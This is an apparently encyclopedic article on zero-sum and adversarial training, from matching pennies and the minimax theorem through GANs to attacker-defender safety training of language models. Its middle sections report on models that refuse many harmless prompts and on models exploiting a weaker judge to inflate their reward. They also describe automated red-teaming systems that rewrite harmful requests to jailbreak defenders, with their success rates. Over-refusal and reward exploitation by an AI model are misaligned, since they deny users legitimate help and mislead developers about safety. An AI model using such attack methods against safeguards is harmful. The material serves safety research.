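# Zero-sum training objectives in machine learning: what training models against each other produces

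## Background: two models trained on opposed scores

Zero-sum training is a group of machine-learning methods in which two models learn at the same time, and whatever raises one model's score lowers the other's by the same amount. Researchers have used it to build image generators, programs that play Go, poker and StarCraft II, and classifiers that stay accurate on deliberately altered inputs. More recently they have applied it to language models, which play text games against copies of themselves, write prompts that make another model misbehave, or argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. As each model improves, it can give the other harder practice without anyone having to write it. However, the models may keep cycling through the same strategies, or settle on behaviour that gets each the highest score it can but is useless to the people who set up the game.

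### A score that moves

A neural network turns an input into an output by a calculation that depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, a developer picks a score that measures how good the outputs are. A program then works out, for each parameter, how much a small increase would raise or lower the score; this list of slopes is the gradient. The program moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that helps, and repeats. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $J$ for the score and $\eta$ for the step size, each gradient step is

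$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta).$$

This works directly when the score changes smoothly with the output. Many scores do not. A game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and no small change to a move makes the result slightly more of a win. Reinforcement learning covers such cases: the model acts, a number (the return) arrives at the end, and the program makes the actions of good episodes more probable and those of bad episodes less so. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, train language models on two-player games with a standard estimate of the gradient. For each episode the program computes

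$$(R - b)\,\nabla \log p(\theta),$$

and it then averages the results over a batch of episodes. Here $R$ is the return of the episode, and $p(\theta)$ is the probability that the model gave to the actions it took in that episode. The baseline $b$ is roughly the return one would have expected anyway, so a win counts for more when a loss was likely. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its average alone.

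In ordinary training the function $J$ stays put. The same parameters earn the same score on Monday and on Friday, give or take sampling noise. Now add a second model, with parameters $\phi$, and train it on the negative of the score. The score becomes $f(\theta, \phi)$, and the program alternates between two steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta f(\theta, \phi), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta \nabla_\phi f(\theta, \phi).$$

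Every change in $\phi$ changes the score for a given $\theta$. *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes on deep learning, describes this as replacing a fixed objective with a dynamic game. This makes the score harder to interpret during training. A constant score could mean that neither model is learning or that both are learning equally fast.

### Payoffs and matching pennies

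In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. In training, the payoff is the number that the gradient steps push up, usually called the reward in reinforcement learning. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero.

According to Nachbar's *Game Theory Basics I* (2023), payoffs in economics usually encode a person's preferences, which an experimenter cannot observe. In model training the payoff is not hidden, because a scorer must compute it before a gradient step can use it. The scorer may be a dataset, a game engine, another program, a person, or a reward model, which is a network that developers train to predict human ratings. Nachbar also notes that adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not change how that player ranks the strategies. Chess, with 1 point for a win,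 ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, is therefore zero-sum for every practical purpose, although the two players' points add up to 1.

Matching pennies is the smallest useful example. Two people, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. If the pennies match, Even wins Odd's penny; if they differ, Odd wins Even's. Each cell of the table gives Even's payoff, then Odd's.

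| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Suppose Even always shows heads. Odd's best response, the strategy that earns Odd the most against this one, is to show tails, and Even loses a penny every round. If Even always shows tails, Odd shows heads and Even again loses every round. Odd does no better with a fixed choice, since Even can copy it. In every cell of the table, one player would gain by switching. From heads-heads, Odd switches to tails, then Even switches to tails, then Odd switches back to heads, and then Even does too, which returns them to heads-heads.

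Randomizing ends the chase. A strategy that assigns a probability to each action is a mixed strategy; one that always takes the same action is pure. Let Even show heads with probability $p$ and Odd with probability $q$. Even's expected payoff per round is the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch, which works out to

$$(2p - 1)(2q - 1).$$

At $p = ½$, Even's average payoff is zero whatever Odd does. At any other $p$, Odd can make Even lose on average. For example, if Even shows heads 60% of the time, Odd can show tails every round, and Even loses an average of 0.2 pennies per round. The same holds for Odd. The game's only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both players to show heads half the time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The value of a zero-sum game is the payoff that the first player gets when both play an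 equilibrium, and for matching pennies it is 0.

Zero-sum games do not typically have an even split between strategies or a value of zero. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) gives the example of a Hider who puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and a Chooser who picks a hand and keeps what is in it. With pure strategies, the Chooser cannot guarantee winning anything, and the Hider can guarantee only that the loss is at most one coin. With mixed strategies, each player uses left with probability 2/3. The Chooser's guaranteed average gain then equals the Hider's maximum average loss, and the value of the game is two-thirds of a coin per round.

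### The minimax theorem and its limits

That the gap always closes in finite games is the content of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved. It was far from obvious. According to Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, the French mathematician Émile Borel had tried to prove it, failed, and expressed doubts that it was true. Let $A$ be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' mixed strategies, so that the expected payoff is $x^\top A y$. Then for any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions there is a number $V$, the value, with

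$$\max_x \min_y x^\top A y \;=\; V \;=\; \min_y \max_x x^\top A y.$$

On the left, the player with $x$ commits to a strategy and the opponent replies with a best response. On the right, the opponent commits first. Replying is never worse than committing, so the left side can never exceed the right. In matching pennies with pure strategies, the two sides are −1 and +1 because whoever shows a coin first loses. With mixed strategies they are equal, so a player can announce the probabilities in advance without losing anything. In 1950 John Nash extended the existence of equilibria to games with any number of players and payoffs that need not sum to zero.

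The minimax theorem does not cover two neural networks trained by gradient steps, partly because of the networks and partly because of the steps. Later versions allow infinitely many strategies, but only if the payoff is concave in the maximizing player's strategy and convex in the minimizing player's. Roughly, a blend of two strategies must do at least as well for a player as the same blend of their payoffs. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) points out that network parameters break this condition. Averaging the parameters of two good networks does not give a network that behaves like an average of the two, and may give a useless one. The theorem also requires a bounded set of strategies. Parameters are unbounded, but a developer can cap their size.

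Without the curvature condition, an equilibrium may not exist. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example of the payoff $\sin(x + y)$, where one player picks $x$ to make it large and the other picks $y$ to make it small. For any $y$, some $x$ brings the payoff to 1, and for any $x$, some $y$ brings it to −1, so at every pair of numbers at least one player could do better by switching. Whoever picks second gets their preferred value, as in matching pennies with pure strategies.

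Mixing could repair this in principle if a developer kept many networks and drew one at random for each round. Gidel and colleagues consider a full probability distribution over network weights impractical, and developers usually train a single pair. But a single network can still randomize its outputs. A game-playing network gives probabilities to moves, and an image generator takes random numbers as input. Many payoffs that are badly behaved as functions of the parameters are well behaved as functions of the distributions the networks produce. For a class of such games, Gidel and colleagues prove that a single pair of large enough networks can come close to an equilibrium between players of limited capacity.

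A proof that an equilibrium exists does not show that gradient steps will reach it. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) list instability, cycling and divergence as known ways to fail, then give what they believe is the first convergence guarantee for two-layer networks. It holds with high probability from a suitable random start, for payoffs of a favourable form, when the two networks take turns updating. It also requires the networks' width to grow with the cube of the number of training examples. This advances the theory, but such guarantees do not cover the deep networks and large datasets that developers use. Training might reach an equilibrium in those cases, but someone has to check whether it did.

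### Three families and their scorers

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into outputs such as images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Its score is high when these probabilities match the images' true origin, and the generator's score is the negative of the discriminator's. The training program can compute both scores because it records which images came from the dataset of real images. Nobody has to define what makes an image realistic, but the score measures only resemblance to the dataset.

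In self-play, a model's opponent is itself, an earlier copy of itself, or a population of such copies. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, traces the method from TD-Gammon, a 1995 backgammon program, through OpenAI Five for Dota 2 and AlphaStar for StarCraft II. The score comes from the game engine, the program that applies the rules and declares the result. In the set-up of Li and colleagues, the engine returns +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because one network plays both sides, its average return across them is always zero, which gives it no gradient to train on. The update therefore treats each side in turn as the learner and holds the other side's play fixed.

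The third family sets an attacker, which a developer trains to provoke failures, against a defender, which learns to resist them. In Jin and colleagues' version, one player picks an image classifier and the other then adds noise to the images to undermine it. The images are labelled, and the attacker gains when the classifier's answer differs from the label. The label must still be right after the change, so the developer has to limit how much the attacker may alter an image. For language models, the attacker writes prompts, and the reply usually has no label to check it against, so another model or a person must decide whether it counts as a failure.

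Two models compete only on what the scorer computes. If a game engine misapplies a rule, both models learn the wrong game. If a harm classifier overlooks some kind of harmful reply, the attacker gets no reward for provoking it and the defender gets no practice in refusing it.

### A strong player, a robust model, or information for a person

People who set up such a game may want one or more of three things. The first is a strong player, which gets a high payoff against the opponents it will actually meet. The second is a robust model, whose payoff does not fall far against any opponent. The third is information from the play that lets a person judge something they could not check alone, such as whether an answer is correct. A game that produces one of these may not produce the others.

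Matching pennies shows the difference between strength and robustness. If Odd shows heads 70% of the time, Even does best by always showing heads, which earns an average of 0.4 pennies per round. But that strategy loses a penny every round to an opponent who always shows tails. The 50/50 strategy can't be exploited this way, but it also earns nothing on average from Odd's bias towards heads. The tradeoff is milder in richer games, where an equilibrium player can profit from an opponent's mistakes. Robustness gained through training covers only the attacks that the attacker could find and the scorer counted.

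Information is harder to get, because good play may consist in giving none away. Karlin and Peres describe a game in which a fair coin decides which half of this table of payoffs applies:

| | Heads, left | Heads, right | Tails, left | Tails, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Down** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

One player sees the coin and then picks up or down. Her opponent sees her pick but not the coin, answers left or right, and pays her the amount in the table. Up is better for her after heads and down is better after tails, whatever the opponent does. But if she plays that way, her pick reveals the coin, so the opponent answers up with right and down with left, and she gets 1 or 2, an average of 1.5. If she picks down every time, the opponent learns nothing about the coin, and she gets 2.5 on average whichever answer the opponent gives. No rule that makes her pick depend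 on the coin does better. Her best play is therefore the same after heads and tails, and a person watching it cannot tell how the coin fell. A model that knows whether an answer is correct can be in the same position if its opponent profits from whatever it reveals.

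## Setting the payoffs: attackers and defenders for language models

Safety training of language models is a useful case for learning to write payoffs because no game engine supplies them. A developer typically wants a model to refuse to help with fraud but still answer harmless questions that sound like fraud. Someone has to express that goal as one number for an attacker and another for a defender.

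### From a fixed target to joint training

Developers call the deliberate search for failures red teaming, and at first people did it by hand. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks written by people. It also reported that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while three other types of model did not. Paying people to write attacks is expensive, which limits the number and variety of attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used a second language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier for offensive text scored the replies, and the questions drew tens of thousands of offensive ones. The methods ranged from prompting the attacker to training it with reinforcement learning.

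The chatbot stayed the same throughout, so this was not yet a game between two learners. The attacker had a fixed objective, under which the hundredth variant of a successful attack can receive as much reward as the first.

Researchers next used the attacks to repair the models. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure as a loop: train an attacker against the current model, train the model to resist the attacks it found, and repeat. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a loop of this kind, with a reward model scoring the defender. They prove that the loop converges to a Nash equilibrium under assumptions they call mild.

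When the attacker and defender are trained in turns, the attacker refines its attacks on a model that is about to change, and the defender learns to resist attacks that the next attacker may not use. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out this drawback in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Their system, Self-RedTeam, updates both sides at every step.

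### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam the attacker and the defender are the same network under different instructions. A round runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful requests and of benign requests that resemble them in form.
2. The network, acting as attacker, reasons in private and rewrites the seed to make the defender fail. A harmful seed should stay harmful and a benign one benign.
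3. The network, acting as defender, sees only the rewritten prompt, reasons in private and replies.
4. A classifier called WildGuard gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. The labels fix the payoffs, and the program updates the network on its play in both roles.

Two amounts are at stake, $h$ for harm and $f$ for refusing when one should not, or failing to refuse when one should. The defender wins or loses each of them separately, and the attacker gets the opposite. If a refusal counts as harmless, the combinations come to this:

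| Prompt | Reply | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h + f$ | $-h - f$ |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | $h - f$ | $f - h$ |
| Harmful | Harmful | $-h - f$ | $h + f$ |
| Benign | Harmless answer | $h + f$ | $-h - f$ |
| Benign | Refusal | $h - f$ | $f - h$ |
| Benign | Harmful | $f - h$ | $h - f$ |

If the attacker sent only harmful prompts, a defender that refused everything would get $h + f$ every time, the highest payoff in the table, and would have no reason to learn anything else. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the same defender averages only $h$. A defender that can tell the two apart still gets $h + f$, which is $f$ more per prompt on average. When benign prompts are included, the attacker can also win by making a harmless request look suspicious enough that the defender refuses it.

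A model can have a low rate of harmful replies and still refuse most harmless requests. LifelongSA, one of the defences that Paulus and colleagues tested, alternates between training an attacker and training a defender. It gave harmful replies to only 1.3% of a standard set of adversarial prompts, but it complied with just 11.2% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts.

Self-RedTeam adds two rewards that are not zero-sum. Both roles earn a bonus for following the required format, and the attacker earns another when the classifier puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed. Without the second bonus, the attacker could turn a benign seed into a harmful request instead of disguising it. Half of the seeds go to the defender without rewriting, which keeps the mix of prompts balanced whatever the attacker does.

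### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. A reward model gives each prompt $x$ and reply $y$ a score $s(x, y)$, which is −1 if the reply is unsafe and between 0 and 1 otherwise. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender to raise it:

$$\min_{\text{attacker}} \; \max_{\text{defender}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[s(x, y)].$$

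The theorem assumes that a bare refusal scores exactly 0 because it is safe but low-quality. Under this assumption, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least 0 at a Nash equilibrium.

To prove this, suppose that at an equilibrium some prompt drew a reply that scored −1. The attacker could send that prompt every time and make the average score −1. Since no player can gain by switching strategies at an equilibrium, the average must already have been −1. But then the defender could gain by refusing everything and scoring 0, so this was not an equilibrium.

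"Safe" here means that the reward model does not score the reply −1, so any harm it overlooks counts as safe. A useless defender that refuses every prompt also satisfies the guarantee, because it scores 0 on all of them. The proof treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually sample their replies. With sampling, the argument bounds only the average score on each prompt. A prompt that the attacker never sends at equilibrium could still sometimes get an unsafe reply, if good replies to the same prompt raised the average enough.

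The payoffs used in training differ from those in the theorem. In the table, a refusal earns $h + f$ or $h - f$, never 0. The argument still works if $h$ is larger than $f$, because a refusal then always has a positive payoff and a harmful reply always has a negative one. It doesn't cover the format and rewriting bonuses, which Liu and colleagues interpret as soft constraints on which strategies the players may use. They also note that training may not reach an equilibrium. The theorem is therefore most useful for checking that the payoffs rule out one kind of bad endpoint, but evidence about the models has to come from the experiments.

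### What self-play added

The results compare three versions of each model: as released, after reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, and after self-play. Both kinds of training here also mix in ordinary examples of helpful answers. The figures from Liu and colleagues are the percentages of adversarial harmful prompts that got a harmful reply. HarmBench is a benchmark of attacks prepared in advance against other models. Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models are openly available.

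| Model | Test | As released | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 |

Self-play made all three models safer than their released versions, and they still answered at least 93% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts. They also became better at resisting attack programs that weren't used in training. But training on fixed prompts alone produced most of the same improvement. On HarmBench, the adapting attacker added nothing for two of the three models. It helped consistently on WildJailbreak, whose plain requests had supplied the seeds for training. Self-play also used 50% more training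 samples, because the attacker's prompts were added to the fixed ones, and this may account for part of the gain.

The helpful examples made the model somewhat less safe. Without them, self-play lowered Qwen2.5-7B's HarmBench score to 7.6% (lower is safer), compared with 13.2% for training on fixed prompts. However, the model's win rate in a test of general instruction-following fell from 33% to 21%. Training on fixed prompts caused a similar drop, so training against an opponent was not the cause.

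The evidence for training against an opponent that also learns is stronger for attackers than for defenders. Attacks from self-play were 17.8% more diverse, by a measure of similarity in meaning, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. But they were only about 4% more diverse than the same attacker's attacks before any training, so most of the 17.8% difference seems to come from the other attacker losing variety. Classifying the attacks by tactic supports this, since 86% of that attacker's attacks used the same tactic, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of those from self-play.

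### AdvGame and the gibberish problem

Paulus and colleagues also train both sides at once, but they reject the zero-sum payoffs. In their system, AdvGame, the defender should comply with benign prompts and deflect harmful ones, which means engaging with the request while giving only safe, related information. They argue that if the attacker's payoff were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither compliance nor a good deflection. That would be too easy, and the defender would get little practice against real attacks.

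AdvGame therefore swaps the two criteria for the attacker. When the seed is harmful, the attacker gains if the defender complies, and when the seed is benign, it gains if the defender deflects. For a harmful seed the difference looks like this:

| Reply to a harmful prompt | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | High | Low | Low |
| The harmful answer | Low | High | High |
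| Gibberish | Low | High | Low |

The objection holds for a scorer that grades the quality of replies, but it applies less well to Self-RedTeam. WildGuard's labels record harm and refusal, and gibberish would presumably count as neither. A gibberish reply to a benign prompt would then earn the defender the full $h + f$, so the defender, not the attacker, would benefit from gibberish in that game. The helpful examples and a penalty for moving far from the original model both discourage this.

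AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in three other ways. The attacker and defender are separate networks. The judge, a larger language model, compares outputs in pairs because Paulus and colleagues consider language models better at choosing between two replies than at scoring one accurately. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender writes two replies to each version. The judge picks the better reply to each version, then decides which version served the attacker better. A version that strays from the seed's intent cannot beat one that keeps to it.

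Each comparison yields a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. In the main variant the defender is trained by direct preference optimization, whose loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's rises above what it was under the original model. The attacker has the same kind of loss for its prompts.

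The last difference is weight averaging. The prompts and replies come from a copy of each model whose weights are a running average over training, so a sudden change in one model reaches the other more gradually. The developer keeps these averaged copies at the end.

Paulus and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with a different judge than Liu and colleagues did, so the figures for the same models differ somewhat. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of harmful replies. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts, and Arena-Hard measures general usefulness.

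| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Benign prompts answered (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, as released | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama, as released | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

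On Qwen, AdvGame is much safer but slightly less compliant. The Llama results are more mixed. AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN, and both methods produce a model that refuses more than a quarter of the benign prompts.

### Which change made the difference

AdvGame changed several things at once, so the payoffs may not be responsible for these results. Paulus and colleagues trained a variant, AdvGame-GRPO, that is closer to Self-RedTeam. It uses GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that works from numerical scores. They also removed parts of the full method one at a time. The figures are again percentages of harmful replies, all for Qwen2.5-7B.

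| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Full AdvGame, attacker fixed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Full AdvGame, replies scored singly | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Full AdvGame, no weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

AdvGame-GRPO uses the changed payoffs and improves on Self-RedTeam by only 1.9 points on HarmBench, though by much more on WildJailbreak. Even these gaps are weak evidence about the effect of the payoffs, because the variant also has separate weights and a different judge. The full method without weight averaging keeps the new payoffs, the separate weights and the paired comparisons, yet does worse than Self-RedTeam on both benchmarks. The comparison includes no run that restores zero-sum payoffs and keeps the rest of AdvGame unchanged, which is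 what a test of the gibberish argument would need.

The row for the fixed attacker helps show how much a learning attacker matters. In that run, the attacker learned to produce the right format but not to attack better. The rate on HarmBench barely changed, from 4.7% to 5.1%, while the rate on WildJailbreak roughly doubled. Self-RedTeam showed a similar pattern compared with training on fixed prompts. In both systems, a learning attacker clearly helped on WildJailbreak but made little difference on HarmBench for Qwen2.5-7B. For AdvGame, the judging method and weight averaging mattered more than whether the attacker learned.

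Weight averaging is not a safe default either. When Paulus and colleagues added it to the GRPO variant, the share of harmful replies on HarmBench rose from 14.9% to 33.6%.

### Making the choices in order

The first choice is the scorer, since every other choice depends on what it can detect. In AdvGame, scoring replies one at a time gave higher rewards during training than comparing them in pairs, but produced a less safe model. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which Paulus and colleagues take as a sign that the models were exploiting its weaknesses. A developer therefore needs a second scorer that is not used in training. Liu and colleagues trained with one safety classifier and tested with another. The gains held up, which suggests that the defender had not merely learned the quirks of the classifier used in training.

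Whether the game should be zero-sum depends on that scorer. Opposite payoffs are suitable if every reply that is bad for the defender is a failure the developer wants to find, but if some bad replies are merely worthless, the attacker needs a payoff of its own. A developer can also train the players to cooperate. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains its agents to collaborate for safety, which Paulus and colleagues describe as joint training of the defender and the safety judge. Neither player then gains by making the other's output worse. But a purely cooperative payoff does not reward finding new attacks, so the developer must get difficult prompts elsewhere.

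Sharing weights between the attacker and defender saves memory and time. Self-RedTeam's runs took about two to four hours on four GPUs, while AdvGame's had a budget of 48 hours on sixteen. But sharing weights also lets habits pass from one role to the other. With Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam's attacker refused to write an attack in 25% of cases, although with the Qwen models it almost never refused. For a model that people will use, it is more worrying if the attacker's habits pass to the defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a network that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend extra safeguards against misuse of the attacker role.

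Separate weights also give the developer an attacker to use on other models. With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 55.6% of HarmBench requests against the released Qwen model. This rate is comparable to that of established attack programs, which search for a successful prompt by trial and error. A developer who wants only an attacker can train one without also training a defender, as Perez and colleagues did. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) belongs to the same line of work.

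Before training, the developer can work out what each trivial strategy would earn. These include refusing everything, complying with everything or writing gibberish for the defender, and declining to attack or changing the intent of the seed for the attacker. If any of them earns as much as the intended behaviour, the payoffs need to change. AdvGame blocks changes of intent more firmly than Self-RedTeam does, because a prompt that changes the seed's intent cannot win a comparison in AdvGame, while in Self-RedTeam it only loses a bonus, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh.

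This calculation does not replace a test of the trained model. Llama trained with AdvGame-GRPO gave harmful replies to only 1.7% of HarmBench's adversarial prompts, the lowest rate among the methods compared on that model. But it complied with only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, even though its training used the swapped payoffs and plenty of benign prompts.

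## Working out the equilibrium: why an optimal critic ends up with nothing to say

For a few games, a developer can calculate where training would end if both players kept improving as far as they could. The best-known case is the generative adversarial network, where some short algebra gives the best critic against any generator, and then the equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the generator reproduces the data exactly, and the critic gives every image in the data the same score. This suits a developer who wanted a generator, but the constant score means the critic can't be used afterwards to check outputs.

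### The GAN objective and the best critic

The critic in a GAN is its discriminator. Let $D(x)$ be the probability it gives to an image $x$ being real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave the two players this payoff:

$$\min_{G}\,\max_{D}\; V = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

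Here $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the distributions of real and generated images, and the logarithms are natural. The critic is trained to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it. The first term is high when the critic gives real images high probabilities, and the second is high when it gives generated images low ones. Neither term can exceed 0, so $V$ is at most 0, the value it takes when the critic is always certain and right.

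A critic that ignores the image and always outputs ½ scores $\log ½ + \log ½ = -\log 4$, or about −1.386, whatever the generator does. The best critic can therefore never score less than −1.386.

To find the best critic, hold the generator fixed and suppose there are finitely many possible images. The payoff is then a sum with one term for each image:

$$V = \sum_x \big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D(x)) \,\big].$$

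If the critic can choose its output for each image separately, it can maximize the terms one at a time. Write $a$ for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b$ for $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ and $y$ for $D(x)$. The slope of $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ is $a/y - b/(1-y)$, and it is zero when $a(1-y) = by$, which gives $y = a/(a+b)$. The expression curves downwards everywhere, so this is its maximum, and the best critic is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

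The same argument works for infinitely many images, with an integral in place of the sum. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018) proved in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* that no other critic does as well if the generator gives positive probability to every image.

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls this critic a "local density-ratio object". The score it gives an image depends only on how common that image is in the data compared with the generator's output. If the dataset contains many blurred photographs and the generator makes few, the best critic gives a blurred image a high score.

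### From the best critic to the equilibrium

The generator's problem is now to lower the payoff that the best critic gets. Let $M$ be the average of the two distributions, $(p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{gen}})/2$. Then $D^* = p_{\text{data}}/2M$ and $1 - D^* = p_{\text{gen}}/2M$. Each logarithm in $V$ splits into a comparison with $M$ and a constant $-\log 2$, so

$$V = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, M) - \log 4.$$

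The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over draws from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are the same. Half the sum of the two divergences above is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\log 2$ for distributions that do not overlap. The result is

$$\max_D V = 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{gen}}) - \log 4.$$

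The generator therefore does best by making the divergence zero, which it can do only by matching the data. At that point $D^*$ is ½ for every image and the value of the game is −log 4. The trivial critic gets the same value, so looking at the image no longer helps.

An example with three possible images shows how the critic loses its usefulness. Suppose the images are a cat, a dog and a horse.

| Image | Share of the data | Share of the generator's output | Best critic's output |
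|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.714 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Horse | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.286 |

The critic's output for the cat is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.2)$, and its other outputs are calculated the same way. The critic's payoff is −1.253, compared with −1.386 if it always output ½, and the divergence between the two distributions is about 0.066.

These outputs are enough to correct the generator. Dividing $D^*$ by $1 - D^*$ gives the ratio of the data's share to the generator's, which is 2.5 for the cat, 1 for the dog and 0.4 for the horse. Multiplying the generator's shares by these ratios gives $0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.5$, $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$ and $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, which are the shares in the data. Against the corrected generator, the best critic outputs 0.5 for all three images, and the value falls to −1.386.

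Training has transferred the critic's information about the difference between the two distributions to the generator, but not in a form that an overseer can query. Goodfellow and colleagues list a GAN's lack of an explicit representation of $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ among the method's disadvantages. The generator can produce cats in the right proportion, but it can't compute how probable a given image is.

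A GAN critic's output carries no information at the equilibrium because the generated data no longer differ from the real data. The critic is rewarded for revealing any difference it can detect, whereas in the game with the hidden coin, a player who knew how the coin fell did best by concealing it.

### Other losses lead to a constant critic too

The logarithms determine the number ½, but the critic's score is constant for a more general reason. Suppose that at an equilibrium the generator matches the data, and the critic scores cats higher than horses. Since the generator produces both, it could raise its payoff by producing more cats and fewer horses. No such gain is possible at an equilibrium, so the two scores must be equal. The same reasoning applies to any pair of images in the data. Similarly, in matching pennies, Odd's equilibrium strategy gives Even the same expected payoff from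 heads as from tails.

Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun (2016), in *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved this for a critic that does not output probabilities. It gives each image a number called an energy, which should be low for real images and high for generated ones. For a real image $x$ and a generated image $x'$, the critic minimizes

$$D(x) + \max(0,\; m - D(x')),$$

while the generator minimizes $D(x')$. The positive number $m$ is a margin. Once a generated image has an energy above $m$, the critic gains nothing by raising it further, although the generator still gains by lowering it. The losses are therefore not exactly opposed, but the outcome is the same. At every Nash equilibrium the generator matches the data, and there is a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and $m$ such that the critic gives energy $\gamma$ to almost every image. If some images had lower energy than others,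 the generator could gain by shifting towards them.

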